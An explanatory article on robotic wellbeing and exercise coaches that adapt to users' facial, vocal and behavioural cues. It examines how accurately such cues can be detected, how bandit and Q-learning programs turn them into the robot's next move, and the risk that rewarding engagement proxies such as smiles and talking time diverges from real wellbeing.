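# Robotic coaches that adapt to users' non-verbal cues, and the risk of optimising for engagement

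## What a robotic coach does and what it means for one to adapt

A robotic coach is a physically present robot that leads a person, the coachee, through structured exercises for wellbeing, learning or health. Some robotic coaches follow a fixed script. Others adapt to the coachee by using a camera and a microphone to pick up non-verbal cues and changing what they say or do next in response. Non-verbal cues are observable signals other than the words spoken, such as facial expression, gaze, posture, tone of voice, and the length of an answer or a silence.

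A session with one such robot, at a technology company in Cambridge, took about ten minutes. The coachee sat alone in a meeting room with the robot, a childlike humanoid 90 centimetres tall with a screen for a face. It explained the week's exercise and asked for a good memory from the past week. The software then chose whether to summarise what the coachee had said, ask a follow-up question about it, or ask for another memory. The coachee replied, and the cycle ran for eight turns before the robot closed the session. *VITA* (Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes, 2023) includes a sample exchange on gratitude in which the speaker mentions a yoga class. The robot asks whether she felt more relaxed and concentrated afterwards. When she says yes, it immediately asks for another small thing she is grateful for. A human coach might have stayed with the yoga class a little longer. An adaptive robot uses the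 coachee's behaviour to make choices such as whether to stay with a topic or move on.

### Uses, and the case for adapting

The Cambridge exercises come from positive psychology, which focuses on people's strengths and good experiences and suits people who are not ill. Other robots have a more clinical task. In *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026) had a small robot guide anxious university students through the homework of cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Robots also tutor children, and many lead physical exercise. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of robots that promote healthy habits, of which 22 dealt with physical activity, from arm exercises to squash, and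 nine with diet. Like gym instructors, the robots mostly gave instructions, demonstrated movements and commented on performance. Praise was much more common than correction (20 studies against six).

Szondy and Fazekas (2024), in *Attachment to robots and therapeutic efficiency in mental health*, rank the roles a social robot can play by how strong a bond each requires. A coach aims to change the user's behaviour, and the bond serves that aim, whereas a companion's purpose is the relationship itself. Their examples of coaches include Autom, a robot that tracked dieters' weight loss and gave each of them feedback. A therapist often works on self-knowledge as well, and in their ranking requires the strongest bond.

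Much of the motive for making robotic coaches adapt comes from people who used robots that could not. In Spitale (2023), *Robotic mental well-being coaches for the workplace*, 26 employees did weekly exercises with a scripted robot for four weeks. Hatice Gunes, who led the research, said in the University of Cambridge's account of it that "participants were hoping there would be more interactivity". *Robotic Coaches Delivering Group Mindfulness Practice at a Public Cafe* (Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes, 2023) reports the same complaint from a café where a scripted robot led group meditation for seven people. Several of them wanted the robot to greet them by name or look at whoever was talking, and one did not think it cared how anyone felt.

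These interview remarks come from small groups and show what people asked for, which may differ from what would do them good. The office workers still said they found the exercises helpful, and the café group conceded that meditation does not really need a robot that acknowledges each person. The robot's body may also explain part of the disappointment. In the office study, employees who worked with a toy-like robot felt more connection with it than those who had a humanoid, although both robots had the same script, voice and facial expressions. The researchers guess that a humanoid leads people to expect a real conversation. If so, a less humanlike robot might reduce some of the disappointment without adapting to anyone.

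Designers have reasons besides the complaints to make a coach adapt. An exercise coach that can see the user can correct a movement before it causes injury, and people may differ in how much feedback they want while they exercise. *Older Adults' Preferences for Feedback Cadence from an Exercise Coach Robot* (2026) describes an online study in which people over 60 judged videos of a robot that gave feedback at different rates, so that a future robot could match its rate to their preferences. Physical rehabilitation takes months or years, and *Brain-Robot Interface for Exercise Mimicry* (2025) points out that rapport with an instructor can help patients keep up their exercises for that long. *Deploying a robotic positive psychology coach to improve college students' psychological well-being* (Jeong, Aymerich-Franch and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar case from medicine, where rapport between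 clinician and patient predicts better health and closer adherence to treatment.

The argument is that a robot that responds to people builds rapport, rapport keeps them doing the exercises, and the exercises do them good. This is reasonable, but each step is an empirical claim, and evidence from human clinicians that rapport keeps people doing their exercises applies to robots only by analogy.

Not everybody wants as much adaptation as possible. Spitale and colleagues kept fixed, pre-written lines around the sentences their robot generated, partly because wellbeing practitioners worried that too much variation in the robot's words could weaken the exercise and had advised them to limit it.

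*Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) describes large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as becoming the core of many future robot coaches. These models make it fairly easy for a robot's sentences to fit what the coachee has just said, which partly answers the old complaint. They don't settle whether the robot should summarise, probe or move on at that moment, or whether a frown or a long pause should affect the choice.

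### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

People who ask for a robot that "adapts" can mean several things. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) sorts these meanings mainly by who starts the change and whether the robot keeps a lasting model of the user.

Customisation is done by the user, who might pick the robot's voice or set how often it sends notifications. In adaptation, the robot responds to the situation or to a cue, as when it turns to face whoever is speaking, and it need not store anything about the particular person. Personalisation extends adaptation by having the robot build a model of one individual and act on it. For example, a robot tutor might learn a child's pace and change its feedback to match, or an assistive robot might fit its reminders to an older person's daily routine. "Adaptation" is therefore also the broader term for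 any change a robot makes to its own behaviour in response to the user or the situation.

The Cambridge robot adapted by choosing its next move based on the turn that had just ended. It also personalised its coaching, because the software kept a separate model for each coachee and kept adjusting it from week to week.

Andriella and colleagues treat the three terms as regions on a continuum, and a single robot can do all three in one conversation. The distinction still affects what a study can show. A single short meeting can test adaptation, but it gives a robot little time to learn anything lasting about a person, so it provides little evidence about personalisation. Users' control also differs, because they know what they have changed when they set a volume but may not notice when a model inferred from their behaviour shapes what the robot does. Some users still want a lasting model. In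 the design sessions behind *Robots as Mental Well-being Coaches* (2022), participants said that a robot they met repeatedly would need to remember earlier sessions.

### How a session looks to a learning program

Many adaptive robots follow rules written by hand. The robot that Jeong and colleagues placed in students' rooms opened with small talk, classified the answer as positive or negative, and replied that it was glad or sorry. Other robots learn their rules by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which choices score highest on a numerical measure its designers defined. The memory exercise can illustrate four terms from reinforcement learning that recur in the research.

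The state is the information the program has when it chooses what to do next. In the Cambridge sessions, it included the week's exercise, how long the coachee had spoken and stayed silent, which moves the robot had already made, and whether a detector had flagged an interaction rupture. A rupture is a moment when the exchange goes wrong and the coachee shows awkwardness or reacts to a robot mistake. The language model handled the coachee's words, but the state did not include them, so the part of the program that chose between summarising, probing and moving on could not take them into account.

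An action is one of the moves available to the robot. The reward is a number that the program is designed to maximise over time. The Cambridge team based its reward on how long the coachee talked and on facial valence, a software estimate of how positive an expression looks, compared with the coachee's usual expression. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in a given state, such as "after a short answer, ask a follow-up question". A programmer can write the policy, or a program can learn it. The robot in the student rooms had a policy written by a programmer and no reward.

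A learning program of this kind usually takes into account more than the coachee's next reaction. It can choose an action that gets a flat reaction now if past interactions suggest that a livelier one will follow. But it is still only trying to increase the same number over time. If that number measures only how much the coachee talks and smiles, then what happens to the coachee after the session counts only if it affects how much they talk and smile later.

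Rewarding the program directly for improving wellbeing is difficult, mostly because of timing. The program makes eight choices in ten minutes and needs a score for each, but a wellbeing questionnaire can be given at most once a session, and the changes it is meant to detect take weeks. Designers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they care about. Proxies are common in research, and a good one is very useful, but it is hard to know whether a particular proxy is good.

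### What "engagement" can mean

The usual proxy is called engagement. In *Adaptive Robotic Mental Well-being Coaches*, Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes (2023) describe their goal as a coach that "can sustain user engagement in the long term", and many other papers state similar goals. "Engagement" can mean at least three different things.

One is momentary engagement, meaning attention, positive expression or talkativeness during the session. In a study by Jeong and colleagues, trained annotators watched recordings of students with the robot and marked whether each student was on task or off it, whether face and body showed satisfaction, confusion or boredom, and whether attention was focused, idle or distracted. The researchers separated attention from being on task because a student can face the robot and answer when asked while giving it very little thought. They also counted words, which earlier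 researchers had used as a proxy for engagement in conversation. A camera and a microphone can provide rough measures of most of this within seconds, so momentary engagement is the easiest kind to turn into a reward.

Another is continued use, or whether people come back. The obvious measure is attendance. In the café, the first group of four shrank to three, then two, then returned to three. Pace is another measure. Jeong and colleagues designed seven daily sessions, but their students took about twelve days on average to finish them, and one took 45.

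Commitment to the exercise can also continue when the robot is absent. The student-room robot asked its coachees to write a letter between sessions to someone they had never properly thanked, and later to plan a pleasant experience and savour it. Someone who gives the robot two-word answers but writes the letter is committed to the exercise despite looking disengaged on camera, while someone who chats happily for ten minutes and forgets the letter looks engaged. Gunes said of the office study that a robot can act as a physical reminder to commit to the exercises, but users smiling at the robot would not confirm that they are doing so.

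### Measuring wellbeing itself

Wellbeing outcomes are measures of how a person fares outside the session, taken over weeks or longer. None of the three kinds of engagement is a wellbeing outcome, although any of them might contribute to one. Continued use can be a good or a bad sign. Participants and coaches in *Robots as Mental Well-being Coaches* said that coaching has succeeded when the person no longer needs it, which might take one session or ten. On that view, a coachee may stop coming because the coaching worked. The participants and coaches made an exception for practices such as mindfulness, which people can keep up indefinitely without any particular problem to solve. Falling attendance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the coaching was for.

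Researchers mostly measure wellbeing by asking people about it. Both Spitale and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues used Ryff's Psychological Well-being Scale, a questionnaire on which people rate how true statements about their lives are for them. The answers give scores on six sub-scales: autonomy, environmental mastery (roughly, coping with the demands of daily life), personal growth, positive relations with others, purpose in life, and self-acceptance. People fill it in before and after the programme, and the researchers compare the scores. Hardly anything on that list would be visible on a person's face during a ten-minute talk about gratitude. But because the scores are self-reported, somebody who has grown fond of the robot may answer more warmly for that reason. Researchers also cannot tell from a rise in the scores alone whether it was caused by the robot, the exercise, or other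 good events that month.

Kian and colleagues found that stress, anxiety and negative mood fell within a single laboratory session among 103 students. Feeling better by the end of a session is worthwhile, and closer to a coach's purpose than a word count, but we can't infer from it how the students were doing a month later.

Few studies measure longer-term effects or changes in health. In Xu and colleagues' review, 14 of the 18 laboratory studies and 11 of the 20 field studies consisted of one meeting with the robot. About half of the studies relied on self-reported motivation, and only one tracked a health outcome such as body mass index. The review excluded studies concerned only with mental health, so the figures cover robots that promote things like exercise and healthy eating.

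That leaves two independent questions to answer from the evidence on adaptive coaches. The first is whether a coach that adapts helps people more than the same coach running the same exercises from a script. The second is whether the signal a robot adapts to, such as a smile or a long answer, rises and falls with how well the person is doing.

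## How well a robot can read non-verbal cues

A robot that responds to a smile or a pause needs software to detect it in video and sound. The software often fails, and researchers can measure how often. Even when it detects a smile, the smile may not mean what the designer assumed. Better cameras don't settle what a smile means, which is an older dispute in psychology.

### From video and sound to an estimate

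Research teams mostly use the same free programs. OpenFace examines each frame of video, usually 30 a second, and estimates how strongly each of 17 facial muscle movements shows in it. Psychologists call these movements action units. A smile, for example, combines the cheek raiser and the lip corner puller. openSMILE computes pitch, loudness and related properties of the voice about a hundred times a second. OpenPose locates 25 points on the body, which a program can use to work out how close a hand is to the face. Another program detects when the coachee is talking, which gives the length of each answer and each pause.

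These are all measurements of movement and sound, and inferring something about the person from them takes a further step. Spitale and colleagues used a ready-made neural network to score the valence of facial expressions. No existing program could detect ruptures in coaching, so the team trained one on recordings in which a person had already marked the ruptures.

### The rupture detector in the Cambridge coach

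The recordings were 100 videos of about ten minutes each from the earlier office study with scripted robots. The team used 35 facial and 25 vocal measurements for each second of video. They left out posture and gesture, which an earlier analysis had found did not help detect ruptures. They then cut the recordings into overlapping ten-second windows and trained neural networks to detect whether each window contained a rupture. They also tried windows of 5, 15 and 20 seconds.

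For testing, they divided the data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, rotated the parts and repeated the whole procedure ten times. No coachee appeared in both the training and the test data, so a network could not score well by learning one person's habits. The best type of network produced these averages:

| What the network received | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
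| Face only | 59% | 63% | 59% |
| Voice only | 73% | 78% | 73% |
| Face and voice merged in one network | 55% | 58% | 55% |
| Separate face and voice networks, with the more confident one deciding | 68% | 81% | 53% |

The team installed the version in the last row because of the figures in the other two columns, recall and precision, although the voice-only network was more accurate. Recall is the share of real ruptures that the detector finds. At 53% recall, it finds 53 out of 100 and misses 47. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. At 81% precision, those 53 correct alarms come with about 12 false ones.

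The team preferred precision after talking to a human coach. An alarm gives the robot a reason to attempt a repair, such as an apology, and they concluded that repairing a conversation in which nothing has gone wrong can be very damaging in coaching. That is plausible, but on the same 100 ruptures, the voice-only network would have found 73, which is 20 more than the system they chose, and raised about 21 false alarms, roughly nine more. Their choice therefore makes sense only if a needless repair is at least twice as bad as a missed rupture. The comparison is rough because the voice-only network's recall is identical to its accuracy, which suggests that the paper may have averaged recall over windows with and without ruptures.

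These figures may also overstate the detector's accuracy. Calm windows, those without ruptures, far outnumbered the rest, so the team discarded many of them before training and testing. If the remaining set was evenly balanced, the detector raised a false alarm in about 12 of every 100 calm windows. A real session has a higher share of calm windows. Ruptures took up roughly a quarter of the office recordings released by Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (2024) in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*, and at that rate only about 60% of the alarms would be correct. The true figure could be better, since the method for discarding windows tends to keep the calm ones that most resemble ruptures. But the detector also misses nearly half the ruptures, so the fact that it logged none when the robot was later deployed does not show that those sessions went smoothly.

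### Competitions to detect a robot's mistakes

Detectors are hard to compare unless researchers test them on the same recordings. Since 2024, a yearly competition, ERR@HRI, has supplied shared recordings and a baseline model for entrants to beat.

The 2024 competition used 89 of the office coaching sessions. The baseline that Spitale and colleagues provided was 68% accurate at detecting ruptures, but ruptures filled 34% of the test recordings, so a program that never reported one would have been 66% accurate. A fairer measure here is macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to moments with and without ruptures. The baseline scored 0.42 out of 1, and by my calculation the program that never reported a rupture would have scored 0.40.

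The winning entry did better. Wachowiak, Tisnikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI*, found that their model depended heavily on data about who spoke when, and that posture data made it worse. This fits the Cambridge result that voice was more useful than the face. It also suggests that much of what these programs detect is broken turn-taking, such as a robot talking over someone, which they can detect without recognising how the person feels.

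For 2025 the organisers switched to robots and voice assistants that run on large language models. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) supplied 16 hours of conversation with 42 people. Its baseline detected about 40% of the robots' errors and raised 163 false alarms in 20 test sessions, or about eight in a conversation of under ten minutes. Two teams beat it. Part of the difficulty would remain even with better software, because users did not react to every error.

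The 2026 competition provided only webcam video of faces. In one task, 45 people had watched clips, most of which showed a robot or a person failing at something, and the program had to tell from a viewer's face whether the clip contained a failure. In the other, 29 people had watched clips that stopped before the outcome, and the program had to tell whether each viewer expected things to end well. The baselines in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) performed close to chance, with a macro F1 of 0.50 on the first task and 0.56 on the second, where guessing earns 0.5. Three teams beat the baseline on at least one task. Being interrupted by a robot provokes a stronger reaction than watching a clip at home, so faces may reveal more in a coaching session.

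### What the office coachees' faces, voices and bodies showed

In *Longitudinal Evolution of Coachees' Behavioural Responses to Interaction Ruptures*, Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (2023) examined how the 26 office workers' behaviour changed over four weekly sessions. Among the 23 people with complete video, ruptures fell from a median of 20% of the session in the first week to 7% in the fourth.

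Facial movements associated with laughter and suspicion weakened between the first week and the last. The typical coachee spoke for 42 seconds in the first session and 106 in the fourth. Silence fell until the third week and then rose to about 200 seconds, slightly above where it had started, although the paper's abstract describes coachees as less silent in the last week. Coachees also brought their hands closer to their faces in the fourth week, a gesture that earlier research had linked to self-disclosure.

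Coachees found the fourth exercise, on optimism about the future, the hardest, so the researchers interpret the longer silences, quieter voices and hand-to-face gestures as signs of reflection. If they are right, a program that treats silence as disengagement would have misread the session in which coachees reflected most. But the coachees were also more familiar with the robot by then, so the study cannot show whether the exercise or the familiarity caused these changes. One member of the research team did all the annotation, and the analysis tracked changes over weeks but did not test how well each cue identifies a rupture at a given moment.

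The researchers also noticed that laughter expressed discomfort more often than enjoyment. Software that rates facial valence, or how positive a face looks, would probably give a nervous laugh a high score. Comparing the laugh with the person's usual expression would not help, because even a nervous laugh looks more positive than a resting face.

For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) recorded 49 people using a coffee-making robot in a university hallway. Nearly all of the robot's 43 errors provoked some visible or audible reaction. People smiled during 60% of the errors, but they also smiled outside errors in 62% of the interactions. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because an interaction lasts several minutes and gives people more time to smile than a single error does. Still, a smile was poor evidence of whether the robot had made an error. People grimaced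 only during errors, so a grimace was good evidence that something had gone wrong, but just 21% of errors produced one.

Detection of robot errors is easier to verify than detection of a coachee's feelings, because a researcher can see from the recording whether the robot made an error but not whether the coachee felt content.

### The dispute over reading emotion from faces

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known case against reading emotions from faces. It challenges the common assumption that a person's emotional state can be readily inferred from facial movements. The review covered more than 1,000 published findings and concluded that typical study designs fail to capture how differently people convey and interpret emotions in real life, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression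 Research Outlined in New Report*. The reviewers also say, in Neuroscience News' *Emotion-detection applications built on outdated science*, that software may detect a facial movement correctly without detecting its psychological meaning.

People who feel an emotion may not make the expected facial expression, and people who make the expression may be feeling something else. Psychologists say an expression has reliability when the first problem is rare and specificity when the second is rare, which resemble recall and precision respectively. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* describes a test of both using photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Their expressions varied even though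 one might expect acting to make them more stereotyped.

Context can change what an observer sees in the same face. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett uses a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. The face is easy to misread on its own, but the full photograph shows that she is triumphant. A coaching robot usually has a close-up of the coachee and knows less about the surroundings than a human coach would.

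Some evidence counts against the critics' view. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports on people in North America, Europe and Japan who watched 2,185 emotional videos. Viewers' combined facial responses to each video predicted their average experience of it very well, and facial movements had largely the same meaning across the cultures. However, many expressions were subtler in Japan, and individuals varied a great deal everywhere.

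These findings can be reconciled. Averaging over many viewers cancels out individual quirks, so faces can show how a crowd responds to a video but still be a poor guide to one person at one moment, and a coach works with one person at a time. The cultural difference matters too, since software trained on more expressive faces might rate a contented Japanese coachee as indifferent.

The same concern applies to neurotype (differences in how people's minds work, such as autism), but there is less evidence about it. Clinicians sometimes treat non-verbal behaviour as a possible sign of autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or depression. If those conditions affect a person's expression or gaze, a robot could mistake the effect for boredom. The Cambridge detector's published results include no separate accuracy figure for autistic people, and the office study that supplied its training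 data screened out employees with higher levels of anxiety and depression.

### Personal baselines and combined signals

One reply to the critics is that a robot can learn what is normal for each coachee, and results from training on one person at a time are encouraging. Liu (2025), in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, trained models on individual participants, and the best detected robot errors with an average accuracy of 93.5% across 26 people. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, detected errors using a neck-worn camera that films the chin from below. Their detector beat models using OpenFace or ordinary video, and generalised especially well to new data from the same person.

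Training a robot to read a particular person requires labelled examples of that person's reactions, which a coach doesn't have when it first meets someone. A baseline corrects for how expressive a person is, but it doesn't establish what their expressions mean. If someone laughs when uncomfortable, the robot would need examples of that laughter labelled as discomfort.

Combining signals should in principle resolve ambiguities, so that a smile with a tense voice counts differently from a smile with a relaxed one, but the coaching data give this only modest support. Merging face and voice in one network made the Cambridge detector worse than using either alone, and keeping the networks separate improved precision but lowered recall. The datasets were small, and a model that takes more measurements as input needs more examples to learn from. A larger or better-designed system may combine the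 signals more successfully.

*Summary of ABAW 10th AH 2nd CVPR 2026* (2026) reports that the best entry in a 2026 competition on recognising ambivalence or hesitancy in video reached a macro F1 of 0.73, against a baseline of 0.34. One team combined facial movements, sound and a transcript but reached only 0.54, so extra signals did not guarantee a good result. A system with a transcript can also use the words themselves, which is helpful to a robot but makes the score a weaker measure of how well it reads non-verbal cues.

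### Language models that look at faces

Some language models now accept images as well as text, so a designer could ask one what a face shows instead of using much of the usual chain of programs. Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2025), in *Using Nonverbal Cues in Empathic Multi-Modal LLM-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On 1,400 still photographs, its top choice among seven categories matched the label 86–87% of the time. The researchers had picked photographs on which human raters agreed strongly, so the expressions were relatively clear. On 54 video clips of one to six seconds, accuracy fell to 53–58%. When the model received 52 numbers describing the face instead of a photograph, which would protect privacy better, accuracy was 35–36% and the model chose happiness too often.

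Newer models may do much better on the same tests, but the labels on the test photographs came from observers. Even a model that matched every label would repeat any mistakes those observers made about what the person felt. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, point out that researchers often confuse how accurately observers infer a person's feelings with how observers respond to the look of a face.

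Schmidmaier and colleagues had 200 people discuss a difficult experience with a chatbot. Some used text alone, while others also had their faces analysed by the system. A placebo group had the camera on and believed the chatbot could respond to their expressions, but the system ignored the video. Analysing faces changed the chatbot's wording, but people did not find it significantly more empathic. The placebo group gave a median rating of 54 out of 100 for whether the system had clearly recognised their facial expressions, compared with 61 among people whose expressions it analysed along with their messages. A person's impression that a robotic coach noticed their smile is therefore weak evidence that it did.

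## How a robot turns cues into its next move

Software that detects a pause or a smile produces an estimate, which another part of the system must use to choose what the robot says or does. Some designers write every response in advance. Others define a reward and let a program learn which responses earn it. In the newest designs, a large language model chooses the response without prewritten options or a reward defined by the designer.

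### Rules written by hand

The simplest robots follow rules that link a cue to a response. *Personalized Context-aware Multimodal Robot Feedback* (Kaushik, 2025) describes an exercise robot that watches people do bicep curls and lateral raises. It speaks after a pattern, such as three good repetitions in a row or two mistakes, because a comment on every repetition would overwhelm people.

Rules are easy to inspect and do the same thing every time. But each rule contains a guess about what the cue means, and two sensible designers can guess differently. In *When Should Robots Intervene?*, Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) wrote two sets of rules for one robot, a mobile assistant rather than a coach. Thirty-two people who didn't work in a hospital prepared a tray of food, drinks and pills for an imaginary patient, once under each set of rules. The software estimated which way each person's head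 and torso pointed and how far they stood from the robot.

Under one set of rules, the robot followed people around and offered help whenever they turned or moved to another table without speaking. If they talked to it while facing away, it could ask them to look at it. Under the other set, the robot kept its distance and answered questions whichever way people faced. It volunteered help only when someone turned towards it in silence or reached a table where people were likely to need help.

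People rated the insistent robot as more intrusive than the reserved one (2.9 out of 5, against 1.9), but reported almost the same engagement with both. Fourteen preferred the insistent robot and 15 preferred the reserved one. Some of those who liked the insistent robot said it felt like company in an unfamiliar place. Designers could not have used an engagement questionnaire to decide which rules to write, and neither robot could find out during the task which approach a person preferred. A robot with fixed rules has no reward and does not learn, so if its first offer of help annoys someone, it will still follow the same rules when making the next one.

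### Bandits, which learn what pays

A bandit algorithm learns by trial and error which of a few actions gets the best results. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines must divide the money between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. A robot faces the same problem when it chooses between several kinds of remark.

Gao, Barendregt and colleagues (2018), in *When robot personalisation does not help*, used a bandit in a robot that tutored adults in nonograms, which are logic puzzles solved by filling in squares on a grid. Hand-written rules decided when the robot should speak, based on how long the person had taken over recent moves and whether the last move was correct. The bandit then chose one of four kinds of supportive remark:

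- information, such as an offer to explain the rules again
- tangible help, such as an offer to complete the next step
- esteem support, such as saying that this puzzle is a hard one
- emotional support, such as telling the person not to worry

A last set of rules checked whether the chosen remark suited the situation. Someone who has finished several puzzles and makes a mistake at the start of a new one probably doesn't need the puzzle's rules explained, so in that case the robot said nothing.

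The robot's reward came from progress on the puzzle and from a spoken "thank you". The researchers had told people to thank the robot when they liked a remark and to ignore it when they didn't. These instructions make the thanks much easier to interpret than a smile, although politeness could still distort the signal.

The algorithm, Exp3, keeps a weight for each kind of remark. All four weights start at 1. The probability of choosing remark i is

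p(i) = (1 − γ) × w(i) / (sum of the four weights) + γ / 4

where w(i) is the remark's weight and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the robot explores. After making a remark and receiving a reward x, the program multiplies that remark's weight by

e^(γ × (x / p) / 4)

where p is the probability the remark had when the program chose it. The other three weights stay as they were.

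Suppose γ is 0.4. At the start, each remark has a probability of 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.1, or 25%. The robot happens to offer emotional support and earns a reward of 1. Dividing the reward by the probability gives 1 / 0.25 = 4, so the program multiplies the weight for emotional support by e^0.4, which is about 1.49. The four weights now total 4.49. The probability of emotional support rises to 0.6 × 1.49 / 4.49 + 0.1, or about 30%, and each of the others falls to about 23%. A second reward for emotional support would raise its probability to about 35%.

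Dividing by p makes a reward count for more when the remark was unlikely, because a rarely chosen remark has few chances to be rewarded. If emotional support had fallen to 10%, a single "thank you" would multiply its weight by 2.7 instead of 1.5. The γ / 4 at the end of the first formula ensures that every remark can still be chosen. With γ at 0.4, no remark's probability can fall below 10% or rise above 70%.

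A reward of zero leaves the weights unchanged. A remark that people ignore therefore becomes less likely only when another remark earns a reward, so the robot is slow to stop making remarks that nobody likes.

Gao and colleagues set the learning period at 200 rounds by default, and early tests suggested that three puzzles were normally enough for the robot to settle on a preferred remark for each person. A bandit algorithm should settle on one option if that option really is best. Settling is less clearly right in conversation, where the fifth reassurance in a row may help less than the first, and participants in this study seemed to prefer more variety.

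### Adding context, and its cost

The tutor's bandit kept one set of weights for each person. A contextual bandit keeps separate estimates for different situations, so it can learn that someone responds to one kind of remark when rested and another when tired.

Kaushik built one for the exercise robot. A heart-rate monitor supplied the context. The software calculated how far the person's heart rate had risen from resting towards its estimated maximum, and labelled fatigue as low below 20% of that range, moderate from 20% and high from 40%. The robot chose between a firm and an encouraging feedback style, and changed its face and gestures to match. After a mistake, the firm style might be "Focus on improving your range. Keep pushing!", while the encouraging style would praise the effort first. Each repetition scored 1 for good form or 0 for bad, and the program credited that score to the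 style of the robot's most recent remark.

This robot explored by a different method, called upper confidence bound. For each style, the program estimates the average reward and adds a margin that shrinks the more often it tries the style. It picks the style with the higher total, so a style that looks slightly worse but has had little testing gets another try.

Kaushik simulated an exerciser for whom the best coaching style changed with fatigue. The contextual bandit, which used fatigue data, got good form on 56% of repetitions, against 46% for a bandit without that data. When the best style was the same at every level of fatigue, the contextual bandit did slightly worse because it had to learn that style separately for each of the three levels. In the version where fatigue had no effect at all, it got good form on 70% of repetitions, against 75% for the other bandit.

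These simulations ran for 200 repetitions, but some real exercisers in an earlier dataset had supplied fewer than 40. A wellbeing coach has even less data to learn from, because a conversation has far fewer turns than an exercise session has repetitions. Each cue added to a coaching program (gaze, posture, tone of voice, time of day) divides that limited data into smaller parts.

The choice of reward also matters because people did not always perform best with the style they liked. Kaushik combined data from 29 people who had tried both styles. Only ten had both a clear favourite and a style that clearly improved their form, and the two styles differed for seven of those ten. In a later study, they differed for five of 11 people. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a robot rewarded for approval would have chosen the less effective style for many people. The thesis also notes that,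 over months, people might come to dislike a robot rewarded only for improving their form and stop using it, so a long-term coach may need some reward for enjoyment.

### Choosing a tone for a language model

A robot can also combine a bandit, which chooses how the robot should sound, with a language model, which writes the sentence. Tamantini, Beraldo and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Adaptive Interaction Style Modulation via Reinforcement Learning and Prompted Language Generation* for robots that assist people over long periods. Their example has two styles, neutral and enthusiastic, and the reward is the user's detected emotion.

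The software can detect emotion from the face, body sensors or posture. It converts each emotion to a score for how positive or negative it is and averages the scores over the turn. If the average is at least as high as in the previous turn, the software records a success for the current style. Otherwise, it records a failure.

The program picks the next style by Thompson sampling. For each style, it keeps a beta distribution over the probability that the style succeeds, which narrows as trials accumulate. At each turn, the program draws a random number from each distribution and uses the style with the higher number. Suppose the program starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, and then the enthusiastic style has three successes and one failure while the neutral style has one success and two failures. The means of the two distributions would be 67% and 40%. The program would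 still choose the neutral style about one time in six, so it could raise its estimate for that style if the early failures were bad luck.

Comparing each turn with the one before can misjudge a style. If a detector labels someone's face as neutral throughout two turns, the score doesn't change, and the robot records a success for the current style even though the person may be bored. If someone laughs at a joke and then returns to their usual expression, the robot records a failure for the style in use at that point. These errors may cancel out over many turns, but a session may be too short for that.

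The published sample replies also show how little the bandit controls. When one user says they don't think the activity is helping, the model either thanks them for the feedback and proposes to continue, in the neutral style, or praises their honesty and proposes to keep going together, in the enthusiastic style. The bandit can learn which reply leaves the person looking happier, but it can't choose to stop or ask what is wrong.

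Tamantini and colleagues tested only the writing. They gave GPT-4 ten typical remarks, asked for a reply in each style and used software to rate the sentiment of the replies. The enthusiastic replies were more positive and much longer. This confirms that the instruction changes the wording, but the test didn't involve users' emotions, so it gives no evidence about the learning.

### Reinforcement learning and the Cambridge coach

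Bandits judge an action by the reward that follows it directly. This is a poor fit for coaching, where a good question may produce a long silence first and a useful answer two turns later. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, can give the question credit for the later answer. It keeps an estimate called Q for each combination of state and action. Q stands for the total reward the program expects if it takes that action now and chooses well afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. After each turn, the program moves the estimate part of the way towards

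reward just received + discount × best Q in the new state

Suppose a follow-up question has a Q of 2. The robot asks it and receives a reward of only 1 for the coachee's answer, but the conversation is now in a state where the best action has a Q of 3. With a discount of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. If the program moves the question's Q a tenth of the way from 2 towards 3.7, it becomes 2.17. The Q rises despite the low immediate reward because the question led to a state with a more valuable next action.

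VITA, the software behind the Cambridge coach, uses a version of Q-learning called a deep Q-network, in which a neural network estimates Q instead of looking it up in a table. A control program that runs ten times a second coordinates the other components. When the coachee finishes an answer, one service transcribes the speech while detectors process the voice and face. The Q-network then chooses an action, and the control program turns that choice into an instruction to a language model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The robot speaks the resulting sentence with matching lip movements and gestures.

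The network receives its state as 11 numbers, which describe any rupture, the exercise, the coachee's speech and silence, and the robot's earlier moves. It can then summarise, follow up, or ask for a new episode (another memory or experience). Spitale and colleagues took these three actions from recordings of a human coach, who kept choosing among them. The network can't end the session early or extend it beyond eight turns.

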